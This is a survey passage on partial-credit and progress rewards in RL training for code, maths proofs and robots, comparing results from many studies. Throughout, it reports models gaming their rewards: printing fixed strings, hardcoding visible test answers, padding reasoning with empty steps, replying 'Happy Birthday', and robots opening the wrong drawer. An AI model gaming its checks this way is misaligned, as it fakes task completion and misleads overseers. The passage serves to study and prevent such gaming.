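A pass-rate reward gives a program credit only if it gets some answers right. Some designers also reward a program just for running, on the theory that a model has to write code that runs before it can write correct code.

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write programs in Lua, a language with much less public code than Python. Their usual reward was pass-fail, but in two additional runs they gave 0.2 to programs that ran without errors and printed a wrong answer. The reward from this partial credit rose faster than the reward from correct programs. The model often announced a "draft" answer, then wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0".

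| Run | LiveCodeBench problems in Lua | Held-out Codeforces problems in Lua |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| With the 0.2 bonus, first run | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| With the 0.2 bonus, second run | 20.16 | 15.62 |

The LiveCodeBench gap is weak evidence, because two other pass-fail runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.87 and 21.58, which overlap with the bonus runs' scores. The gap is much larger on the 105 held-out Codeforces problems, which come from the same source as the training problems. That gap and the programs themselves leave little doubt that the bonus did damage.

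It may seem odd that 0.2 could compete with a full reward of 1. But Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used GRPO with division by the standard deviation, and under that formula the size of a bonus can disappear. Suppose one of eight attempts earns 0.2 and the other seven earn 0. The mean is 0.025, so the successful attempt is 0.175 above it. The standard deviation is about 0.066, and

0.175 / 0.066 ≈ 2.65

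Now suppose the one attempt earns 1 instead. The mean is 0.125, the attempt is 0.875 above it, and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The advantage is again 2.65. In general, if one attempt out of G earns a reward r and the rest earn nothing, then

A = (r − r/G) / (r√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1)

The reward r cancels, so in this experiment's groups of 32, a lone program that prints "0" has an advantage of about 5.57, the same as a lone correct program would have.

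The bonus is small only when a correct program appears in the same group. With one reward of 1, one of 0.2 and six of 0, the advantages are about 2.59, 0.15 and −0.46, so the correct program ranks far above the fixed string. But on hard problems a group often has no correct program, and then the fixed string gets the full advantage. RLOO would keep advantages in proportion to the rewards, giving a lone 0.2 among zeros an advantage of 0.2 and a lone 1 an advantage of 1. This also supports Li and colleagues' explanation for why the early speed-up was weaker under RLOO.

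The same calculation applies to any partial credit, including a pass rate. If one program passes a single test out of fifty and the rest pass none, GRPO treats that program like a complete solution. The effect of partial credit therefore depends on how easily a model can earn it without working on the problem. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues saw similar behavior when they rewarded programs for passing only the tests visible in the prompt, which the model could do by writing the expected answers into its code.

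*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) uses a far more generous scale. A program gets 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The share of tests passed supplies the remaining 0.4. Sijwali and Saha give credit for output because a pass-fail reward treats a program that computes a value but never prints it like one with a syntax error. About a quarter of the failures they had examined printed nothing, often because of this small mistake. But a program that prints "0" for every problem also gets 0.6, three times the bonus that went wrong in the Lua experiment. The total reward gives this score a weight of 0.6 and a scan for security flaws a weight of 0.4, so a program that prints "0" and passes the scan earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76 out of 1.

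The experiment was too small to show whether this scale works. Sijwali and Saha trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters and tested each version on 20 problems. After the model learned to imitate worked solutions, 45% of its programs were valid Python. Two versions trained with reinforcement learning dropped to 15% and 25%, and a third, which continued training from one of those, reached 60%. One program from the third version passed at least one test, and none from the other versions did. The paper acknowledges that it had no pass-fail run for comparison, and it doesn't count the programs that printed something irrelevant. The training used PPO, which doesn't compare attempts within a group, so the calculation for GRPO doesn't apply directly. But the bonus can be a problem even if PPO doesn't magnify it, because 0.6 is already most of the functional score.

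### When no attempt ever passes

The clearest evidence that partial credit can lead a model to its first full success comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* and its set of artificial programming problems, DELTA. One family of problems adapts a 2010 puzzle game in which robots carry strips of colored tape. The model has to write a program that accepts or rejects each robot, for example by checking whether its tape contains a certain sequence of colors. The program must be in a language invented for the benchmark, which has only a few simple operations, such as removing a color from the front of the tape or adding one to the end. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems, even with 128 tries at each.

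Pass-fail training made no progress, as expected. Pass-rate training improved scores for about 100 steps and then leveled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. If training had stopped there, partial credit would have looked like a failure too. The researchers then switched the model from this warm-up phase to pass-fail training. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved nearly all of the test problems.

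The warm-up only had to make success possible. Each step used 48 problems with 16 attempts each, or 768 programs. Even at a success rate of one in 10,000, a correct program would appear about once every 13 steps, and pass-fail training can reinforce it.

Li and colleagues tried nearly the same schedule and gained nothing, but on their problems pass-fail training could start without help. A warm-up therefore seems to help when pass-fail training can't start on its own, and there is little reason to expect it to raise the final score otherwise. Even when training needs the help, a warm-up doesn't always work. On a harder family of the tape puzzles, the pass rate rose a little during the warm-up and leveled off, and no program ever passed all the tests.

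Training on related tasks first is an alternative to partial credit. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, training on easier puzzles and then on puzzles about matching color patterns prepared the model for the target family of puzzles, but puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colors as binary digits did not. A warm-up with partial credit avoids the need to find a suitable related task.

Another option is to change the prompt so that success is slightly more likely. For Fortran, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues added a paragraph of advice about common mistakes in the language, which another model had written after reading some faulty programs. Even with this advice, Qwen3-4B solved the training problems in only 0.09% of its attempts before training, or about one success every nine batches of 128 programs. Pass-fail training nevertheless raised its score on the Fortran version of LiveCodeBench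 from near zero to 15%, with the advice removed for the evaluation. Since a success rate this low may be enough, it is worth sampling a few thousand attempts before giving up on pass-fail.

### Whole repositories

Contest problems require one short program written from scratch, but a coding agent more often has to change existing software. In SWE-bench, a standard collection of such tasks, the agent receives a real issue from a code repository. As Verma describes, it then runs commands inside a sealed container, where it can edit files and run tests, until it submits its changes. Some of the hidden tests fail at the start and should pass once the agent has made the requested change. The rest already pass, and they check that the agent hasn't broken anything.

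This second group of tests makes the plain pass rate a poor reward. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, give an example from aiohttp, a Python networking library, where the original code passes 65 of 66 tests. An agent that does nothing therefore gets 0.985, while a perfect fix gets 1. Subtracting a baseline removes the high starting score, but an edit can still lose much more than it can gain. When the researchers scored a set of patches by pass rate, the average loss from breaking existing behavior was 3.71 times the average gain from making progress.

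One comparison tested several rewards on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, using 4,455 repository issues and eight attempts per issue. The run rewarded by plain pass rate collapsed. Its score on held-out issues stayed below the untrained model's for 30 steps in a row, and training ended at about step 50. By then, 58.3% of the positive advantage was going to patches that left the pass rate unchanged, so the agent was learning to avoid risk. A version with fixed weights for harder tests also collapsed. These runs used RLOO, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't have caused the collapses.

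The designer can prevent this collapse by calculating separate pass rates for the requested behavior (f) and the existing behavior (p), instead of pooling all the tests. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two rates, 2fp/(f + p). An agent that changes nothing then gets 0, because it passes none of the tests for the requested behavior. But even with this correction, partial credit only matched pass-fail on SWE-bench Verified, the main test set.

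Another flaw is that the number of tests for a feature has little to do with its importance. One issue in pandas, a data-analysis library, required three behaviors. Three tests covered the first, one test covered each of the others, and four more tests passed whatever the agent did. A patch that achieved only the first behavior passed seven of the nine tests. A patch that achieved only the other two passed six, so it got a lower reward even though it did more of the job.

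Xu and colleagues correct for this by looking at which tests pass and fail together. If several tests give the same results across all eight patches, the method treats them as one. It weights each group of tests in proportion to the number of distinct kinds of patch that fail it, so a test that every patch passes has no weight. In the pandas example, the patch with two behaviors now scores 0.625 and the other scores 0.375. The weights change as the model improves. The full method also scores the code whenever the agent stops to run its own tests, so a good edit can still get credit if the agent ruins it later.

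The table shows the percentage of issues solved on one try.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (Python) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.00 | 12.17 |
| Pass-fail | 34.63 | 16.54 |
| Harmonic mean of two pass rates | 34.45 | 16.92 |
| Grouped and weighted tests, final code only | 35.83 | 19.88 |
| Grouped and weighted tests, with intermediate scores | 38.30 | 20.16 |

This is the best controlled evidence for partial credit in code. On Verified, most of the gain over pass-fail came from scoring intermediate code, and the better weights alone added only 1.2 points. On Pro, where changes often span several files, the weights accounted for nearly all of the gain. The 95% interval for the total gain on Verified runs from 2.1 to 5.3 points, but it covers only variation between issues. The researchers trained each version of the model once, so some of the difference may be luck.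 That is somewhat less likely because the full method also beat pass-fail with a second model, Qwen3-Coder. With four tries per issue, it scored 2.2 points higher on Verified with RLOO and 4.4 points higher with GRPO.

Partial credit also works at a much larger scale, although the evidence there doesn't show that it works better than pass-fail. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 tasks built by the data company Surge AI, where they work. The reward was the share of requested checks passed, but it dropped to zero if any test of existing behavior failed. An agent that passes 3 of 12 checks gets 0.25, but even an agent that passes all 12 gets zero if it fails one of the existing tests. This rule protects existing code without rewarding inaction, since an agent that changes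 nothing usually gets zero too.

The trained model improved on all six benchmarks. Its score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which asks for new features in existing repositories, and from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro. However, Mehta and colleagues did not train a pass-fail version, so the gains could come mostly from the tasks. They argue for partial credit partly because many groups of attempts at hard tasks would be uninformative under pass-fail.

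They also have a more specific reason to expect partial credit to suit this model. Before training, its median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and the failures they read typically missed one or two requirements. In one, the model had built almost an entire feature but put two functions in the wrong place, which made 16 of 137 tests fail. The brute-force program in Li and colleagues' example passed 84% of its tests, nearly the same score, but needed a different algorithm. Rewarding additional passed tests moves the first model closer to a finished feature, but it encourages the second to keep refining an algorithm that can't pass them all. Before choosing the reward, a designer can read a sample of high-scoring failed attempts to find out which kind of failure is more common.

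## Mathematics: grading the final answer versus grading the steps

A mathematics problem usually comes with one reference answer and no test suite, so the simplest verifier checks whether the model's final answer matches the reference. Giving partial credit requires judging the working, usually with a process reward model, which reads a solution and scores each step. Step scores can speed up learning, and combining them with answer checks has sometimes produced better models than either signal alone. But models trained only on step scores tend to find ways to score well without solving the problem, as when one learned to reply "Happy Birthday."

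### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6s gets 1/4, which is correct, so an answer check gives full marks. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified six types of unsound solution among the correct answers of a small model trained on answer checks. Some errors don't affect the answer, as when the model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for |x|. In a "miracle step", the derivation doesn't lead to the correct result, which then appears without justification. Memorization may explain some of these. When the model had to answer without any working, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% for the other types.

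Larger models also reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems that the small model had only ever solved that way. On these, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers came from unsound reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. The rates on ordinary problems are probably lower, and both models date from 2025.

Training a model on answer checks doesn't stop it from reaching correct answers through flawed reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model to review solutions with correct answers from three other models, and it found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of them. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer checks. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers reached through flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

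Their remedy gives a sound, correct solution 1, a correct answer with flawed reasoning partial credit of 0, and a wrong answer −1. Under GRPO, a flawed solution with a correct answer has a positive advantage while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, because the group average is below 0. Once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers, the average is above 0 and training makes those flawed solutions less likely. Compared with checking answers alone, this reward improved accuracy on two sets of competition problems and a science test, and it lowered the share of flawed solutions. Mang and colleagues had a judge grade the whole solution against written criteria, which reduced miracle steps by 71%.

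An answer check can also give sound reasoning no credit. A derivation with nine sound steps and an arithmetic slip in the tenth earns 0, the same as a blank page. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a reward that gives a wrong answer more credit when a larger share of its steps come before the first wrong one, which a large model identifies. Ding and colleagues tried a similar reward. It helped at first, but then progress stalled because the model had learned to write down only the steps it was confident about.

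### How padding can outscore a proof

The best-known training data for process reward models is PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels assigned by people. Because human labels are expensive, later researchers generated labels automatically. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) cut each solution off after a given step and had a model finish it eight times. They labeled the step correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing useful can easily pass this test, since the model can still solve the problem afterward.

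That becomes a serious problem when the reward is the sum of the step scores. Suppose one response is a correct proof in four steps, and another restates the question twelve times in slightly different words without solving anything. A third response is also a correct proof, but the process reward model gives one difficult step a lower score.

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
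| Concise proof | 0.95, 0.92, 0.96, 0.94 | 3.77 | 0.92 |
| Twelve safe steps, no solution | 0.90 each | 10.80 | 0.90 |
| Proof with a difficult step | 0.95, 0.80, 0.96, 0.94 | 3.65 | 0.80 |

When the step scores are summed, padding scores almost three times as much as the concise proof, and each further safe step adds another 0.9. Checking the final answer helps only until the padding gets long enough. With a bonus of 5 for the right answer, the weight Gao and colleagues used, the concise proof rises to 8.77 but still scores less than the padding.

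Their model learned this strategy. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", each of which scored above 0.9, and kept adding steps until the total reward reached 146.42. Later in training, some steps were a single word or an emoji.

The study proposed two remedies, clipping and Delta. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a safe step that scores 0.9 earns nothing and a step that scores 0.3 loses 0.6, so the model can gain only by avoiding bad steps. Delta gives each step its score minus the next step's score. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total from any step onward equals that step's score. Twelve safe steps therefore earn the same total as three, 0.9.

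The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 |
| Answer check | 30.58 |
| Answer check plus summed step scores | 11.16 |
| Answer check plus clipped scores | 30.30 |
| Answer check plus Delta | 30.68 |
| Answer check plus both remedies | 31.44 |

The 11.16 comes from the first of five passes through the training data, and the model got even worse after that. Both remedies prevented the damage, but together they added less than a point to the result from the answer check alone. The finding still matters historically because it showed that process reward models that are good at picking the best of several finished solutions can do harm when a model trains against them.

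### Scoring a solution by its worst step

One false step invalidates a proof, however good the other steps are. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a method, PURE, that replaces the sum of the step scores with the minimum. In the example, the concise proof now scores 0.92 and the padded one 0.90, and repeating a safe step doesn't raise the score.

To put this into an ordinary training algorithm, Cheng and colleagues multiply each step's score rᵢ by a weight:

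weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

Steps with lower scores get larger weights. At the paper's setting of T = 0.1, if three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the worst one gets 99.8% of the weight. The algorithm can then add up the weighted scores as usual, and the total is close to the lowest score. That low total counts against the worst step and those before it, but hardly at all against later steps.

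In one of their training examples, a response began with three planning steps, followed by six calculation steps with several errors. With summed scores, the update made the planning more probable and the faulty calculation less probable, so the model learned to plan and never calculate. With the minimum score, every step became less probable, and the first wrong step's probability fell the most.

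Runs that summed the step scores collapsed at training step 25, even with answer checks added. By training step 80, their average across five mathematics benchmarks was about 30, well below the untrained model's 39.5. Runs that used the minimum step score instead of the sum lasted much longer. The table gives the average scores of the best checkpoint from each run. In the mixed runs, which combined step scores with answer checks, only a tenth of the 8,000 problems had an answer check.

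| Model | Before training | Answers only | Steps only | Steps plus 10% answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Step scores also made training faster. On one of the benchmarks, runs that used them reached the same accuracy as the answer-only run in about 30% as many training steps.

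The 53.3 overstates the benefit of mixing, because most of the lead comes from one contest set, AMC23, where the mixed version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 82.5 and the other two trained versions scored 60. Averaged over the remaining four benchmarks, the three versions are within a point of each other. But for the two other models, the mixture still leads by 2.5 points or more without AMC23, so mixing probably does help, though modestly.

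Training on step rewards alone eventually went wrong in every experiment, at about step 270 in the run that Cheng and colleagues plotted. The model began to answer with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it gives a harmless opening line a high score whether or not anything follows. Taking the minimum step score removes the reward for length, but a response that attempts nothing difficult has no bad step to lower its score. In the example, the twelve safe steps still score 0.90, while the proof with a difficult step scores 0.80. Adding 1 for a right answer raises the difficult proof to 1.80, which puts it ahead. That is presumably why checking a tenth of the answers was enough to keep training stable.

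### Small experiments on grade-school problems

Training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, takes little compute, and experiments with it have produced results that seem to conflict. Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, trained Qwen3-4B with a "hard" reward for the right answer, a continuous reward, and two mixtures that shifted gradually from one to the other. The model reached 40% accuracy with the hard reward, 28% with the continuous one, and 33% with each mixture.

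The continuous reward gave credit for a number close to the right one, for text to which the model assigned a high probability, for length, mathematical symbols and words that suggest steps, and for agreement between the reasoning and the answer. It did not use a process reward model. In training, the model quickly improved on the easier components without getting many more answers right. Even the hard reward was not strictly pass-fail, because a wrong answer in the required layout earned about 0.2.

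This study is weak evidence because each reward had only one run of 200 steps and the test had only 100 problems. If the two sets of results were independent, the 95% interval for the 12-point gap would run from about −1 to 25. The 40% is also strangely low, since another group measured an untrained Qwen3 model of the same size at 63.4% on GSM8K, though with a different setup. The abstract says that the mixtures improved convergence and stability, but they did not improve accuracy, and one of them had the least stable rewards of all. The study does illustrate that a model can be rewarded for appearing to reason. Similarly, *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) mentions two early runs. Accuracy was 34% in the run rewarded by answer checks and 31% in the run rewarded by a judge's partial credit, a gap too small to mean much.

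Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, got the opposite result with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Their step reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched the reference solution, with a penalty for running too long. Training with this reward led to 63.7% accuracy on the full test set of 1,319 problems, compared with 53.8% for the reward that checked the final answer. Matching a reference calculation requires doing some of the problem, and the last calculation is normally the answer itself, so the step reward was harder to earn through style alone.

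The step reward didn't produce better reasoning, however. On 45 problems, only 22% of the step-trained model's solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% for the answer-only model. The step-trained model tended to write long solutions that repeated steps or contradicted themselves. A mixture of 90% step reward and 10% answer check had the highest share of valid solutions, 60%, and reached 61.1% accuracy. Reversing the proportions gave 49.3% accuracy, worse than either reward alone. Palandye and colleagues suspect conflicting signals, but chance differences between single runs could also explain the drop.

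A reward can help even if it ignores the content of the steps. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write 50 candidate reward functions, then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on each. The best function counts the lines in the model's reasoning. It gives 1 point for one line, 2 for two, 3 for three or more, and −1 if the reasoning is missing. With this reward, accuracy on GSM8K was 64.9%, compared with 43.8% without it.

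This works because Ahmadi and colleagues always added the line count to two layout rewards and an answer check, which gave 3 points for an exact answer and −1.5 for a clearly wrong one. By itself, the line count would give full marks to any three lines. The line count and answer check together give 1.5 points to three lines of nonsense with a clearly wrong answer, and 6 to three lines with the exact answer. The cap on the line count matters just as much. Once every attempt has three lines, the line count stops affecting the updates, as DeepSeek's layout check did, and the answer check determines which reasoning is reinforced.

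The trained model doesn't seem to have padded its work. Correct solutions averaged 6.5 lines and wrong ones 5.5, and the correct ones contained more arithmetic. The researchers ranked all 50 candidates on the test problems, which inflates the winner's score, but a gain of 21 points is too large for that to explain all of it. Additions to a reward can do harm even when it includes an answer check. One candidate with harsh penalties left the model at about 3% accuracy.

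### Grading proofs

Many proofs have no final answer to check, so the grader has to judge the argument. If the model writes in a formal language, a proof assistant such as Lean can check each command, called a tactic, without being affected by writing style. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used these checks as step rewards. Every tactic in a complete proof receives a reward of 1. In a failed proof, valid tactics before the first error receive −0.05, and everything from the error onward receives −0.1. Partial success therefore only reduces the penalty, and padding a failed proof can't produce a positive reward.

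Kim and Yun combined these rewards with a pass-fail reward for the whole proof and compared the result with pass-fail alone. Given 32 tries per theorem on MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter prover solved 57.1% with the combination and 55.7% with pass-fail alone. Across two provers, two benchmarks and two numbers of tries, the combination never did worse, but its lead was at most 1.4 points and the measurements varied by up to a point. The gain was probably small because Lean, though an almost perfect checker, can certify that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof. Kim and Yun also tried crediting each tactic with the rewards of later tactics, but training became unstable.

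Ordinary written proofs are harder to grade. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman et al., 2026) had a model write each step of a proof both in words and in Lean, then used Lean's check of the formal step to label the written one. This produced 152,005 labeled steps without human annotation. Training on them raised the share of proofs that a 4-billion-parameter grader labeled correctly at every step from 48.2% to 74.7%. The same amount of training on PRM800K's human labels reached 60.3%, and four commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 71.7% and 80.3%.

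The labels are noisy, though. Another model reviewed 30 steps marked as mathematical errors in each of the two most common categories, and judged 13 in each to be sound. The new grader also chose better proofs from a set of candidates, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train a prover using it as the reward, and the 2024 study showed that a grader can choose well and still be a bad reward.

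Even strong graders often give the right verdict for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests whether a grader's explanation agrees with that of human experts. By this standard, the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, correctly rejected only 55.8% of invalid proofs. A prover trained against such a grader could discover many false proofs that earn full marks.

DeepSeek dealt with this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) by training a second model to check the grader's objections. The grader gives a whole proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound apart from minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. That grade makes up 76% of the prover's reward, and the other 24% depends on how accurately the prover assesses its own proof. With many attempts and rounds of revision, the prover solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International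 Mathematical Olympiad. Shao and colleagues did not train a version without the half mark, so its effect is unknown.

Developers still usually reward the whole attempt, as DeepSeek did for both R1 and DeepSeekMath-V2. Yang and colleagues found in their 2026 survey that nearly all methods for training language models calculate credit from an attempt's total reward.

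## Robots, games and tool-using agents: rewarding progress along the way

A robot or a tool-using agent may take dozens or hundreds of actions before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, which makes success-only rewards hard to learn from. An untrained agent almost never succeeds by accident. If a task takes ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, an agent choosing at random completes it about once in a million attempts. It is also hard to tell from one final score which actions mattered. When an agent fails after 60 turns, basic GRPO makes the actions in all 60 less likely, including the useful ones.

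Designers often use dense rewards, which give credit for partial progress. In recent comparisons, good progress scores clearly beat success-only rewards, but poor ones sometimes did worse. A robot's success rate can rise while a specific kind of failure rises just as fast.

### Two early failures

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for moving along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the target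 points as a badly designed shaping reward. A potential-based bonus would have canceled out over each lap of the lagoon.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another within 7.5 seconds. A reward of 1 for stacking and 0 otherwise was enough when the arm started with the brick in its gripper. When both bricks started on the table, the arm never learned the task. The researchers then added 0.25 for lifting the brick at least 3 centimeters, and the arm slowly learned to grasp. Adding credit for reaching the brick helped it learn to grasp faster, but it still didn't learn to stack. It solved the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as the gripper neared the brick and as the brick neared the stack.

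Some of the reward designs went wrong. In one, the arm flipped the brick over instead of picking it up, because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues identify that point as the underside, which is on top when the brick is upside down. In another design, the arm held the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Stacking was probably still the best policy, since the published reward for a stacked brick is four times the reward for a held one. The arm got stuck for much the same reason as the language models that learned only one of two writing constraints.

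Popov and colleagues also tried starting some attempts partway through the task, for example with the brick already in the gripper. This method depends less on careful reward design.

Designing rewards is still difficult. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that 92% of practitioners tune rewards by hand and 89% report that their rewards are suboptimal. Language models can now write reward programs from a description of the task, but these programs can also reward the wrong behavior. A four-legged robot told to trot may pull itself along with its front legs, dragging its hind legs, and still earn a high reward for forward motion.

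### How a model turns video into a progress score

In simulation, designers can measure progress from the position of every brick. On a real robot, they increasingly estimate it from camera footage using a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on more than a million attempts by 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. The model takes the instruction and eight frames of video, and for each frame it outputs a progress score from 0 to 1 and a probability that the task is complete. The progress labels are based on elapsed time. In an expert demonstration with T frames, frame t has a progress of t/T, so the middle of the video counts as half done.

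This labeling doesn't work for failed attempts, where a robot may stall or drop what it was carrying. Liang and colleagues therefore also trained the model to pick the better of two videos. Some pairs contain an expert attempt and a failed one, and others contain a normal clip and one that runs partly backward. The model also learned to assign zero progress to a video of the wrong task.

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses failed attempts more directly. Annotators mark the moments when a robot stalls, loses progress or recovers, but they don't have to decide what percentage of the task remains. If a cup slips from the gripper, the model has to score the moment after the drop lower than both the moment before it and the moment when the robot has picked the cup up again.

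The designer then has to turn the score into a reward. If the reward at every step were the score itself, a robot that hovered at a progress of 0.9 for 100 steps would collect 90, while one that finished the task in 20 steps would collect at most 20. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of problem a semantic trap. *Robo-Dopamine* and *Event2Reward* avoid it by using the score as a potential and rewarding only changes in it, on top of the reward for success.

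### Progress scores against success alone

Robots have improved quickly when trained with progress scores. *Robo-Dopamine* reports that a policy's success rate rose from almost zero to 95% in about an hour of practice, and *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a rise from about 30% to about 90% over 200 attempts. But these policies might also have improved with a success-only reward, so before-and-after figures don't show how much the progress scores contributed.

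Nie, Fan and colleagues compared a success-only reward with three learned progress scores on 40 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The tasks are split into four groups, and every policy had the same amount of practice within each group. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 36.8 | 47.4 | 66.4 | 26.8 |
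| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 31.7 |
| Robometer | 34.0 | 60.6 | 56.4 | 40.9 |
| Event2Reward | 46.9 | 72.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 |

Robo-Dopamine and Robometer helped on two groups of tasks but not on the other two, and Robometer lowered the result on Goal by ten points. With limited practice, even a potential-based bonus can make the robot perform worse if the score rewards wrong moves. Event2Reward did best in every group and beat the success-only reward by 18 points on average. However, its own developers ran the comparison. They adapted Robo-Dopamine with a single demonstration per task, following that method's usual procedure, while Event2Reward and Robometer got 200 attempts per group.

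The same researchers also trained real robot arms for 30 minutes per task. On three precise insertion tasks, such as plugging in a cable, success averaged about 23% with the success-only reward, 38% with Robometer and 60% with Event2Reward. On three easier tasks the figures were 67%, 82% and 90%.

In a separate experiment, a score trained only on the clock led to an average success rate of 19.6% over the course of training, and adding the comparisons around stalls and drops raised that to 36.7%. Training on the comparisons alone did not work as well. That version ordered moments correctly more often than the others, but its scores varied by only about 0.002 within an attempt, so the robot received almost no reward for progress.

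Partial credit can help even when it arrives only at the end of an attempt. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained vision-language models to score whole attempts at three simulated tasks, either as pass-fail or by how far the robot got. Policies trained on the learned progress scores improved nearly as fast as those trained on the simulator's true pass-fail signal, while those trained on the learned pass-fail scores did much worse. Partial credit therefore helped when the verifier was inaccurate, but it was no better than an accurate pass-fail reward. A plausible reason is that mistaking a near miss for a success adds less unearned reward on a progress scale, where a near miss already earns most of the reward, than under pass-fail, where it should earn none.

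Liang and colleagues found that training with their progress score took only a quarter to a half as much practice as training with a success-only reward on two simulated tasks. They chose those tasks because training with the success-only reward eventually reaches nearly 100% success on them. As with contest programming, the progress score sped up learning on these tasks but did not improve the final result.

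### More successes and more wrong drawers

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that a better policy doesn't prove that the score measures progress accurately. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. The researchers told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in 14.1% it opened the upper drawer further instead.

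Training against Robometer's estimate of success raised the success rate by 10.2 points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own measure of completion raised them by 13.9 and 1.6. The effect carried over to a real robot arm, with 120 trials per row:

| Training | Success (%) | Wrong drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
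| True completion | 20.0 | 10.0 |

The explanation is similar to the one for mediocre answers in language models. Luo and colleagues consider training that maximizes reward while a penalty of strength β holds the policy near its starting point. In the ideal case,

new share = old share × (average of e^(r/β) for that outcome) / (average of e^(r/β) for all attempts)

If the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average reward r is above the average for all attempts. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average for all attempts was 0.32. These figures and the starting rates imply an average of about 0.18 for the remaining failures. Successes and wrong-drawer failures therefore both become more common, replacing attempts in which the robot accomplished almost nothing.

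The usual checks don't catch this, because the success rate rises and Robometer looks accurate. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy, it scores the success higher 85% of the time, but most of those failures are easy to recognize. For wrong-drawer failures, the figure drops to 54%, close to chance.

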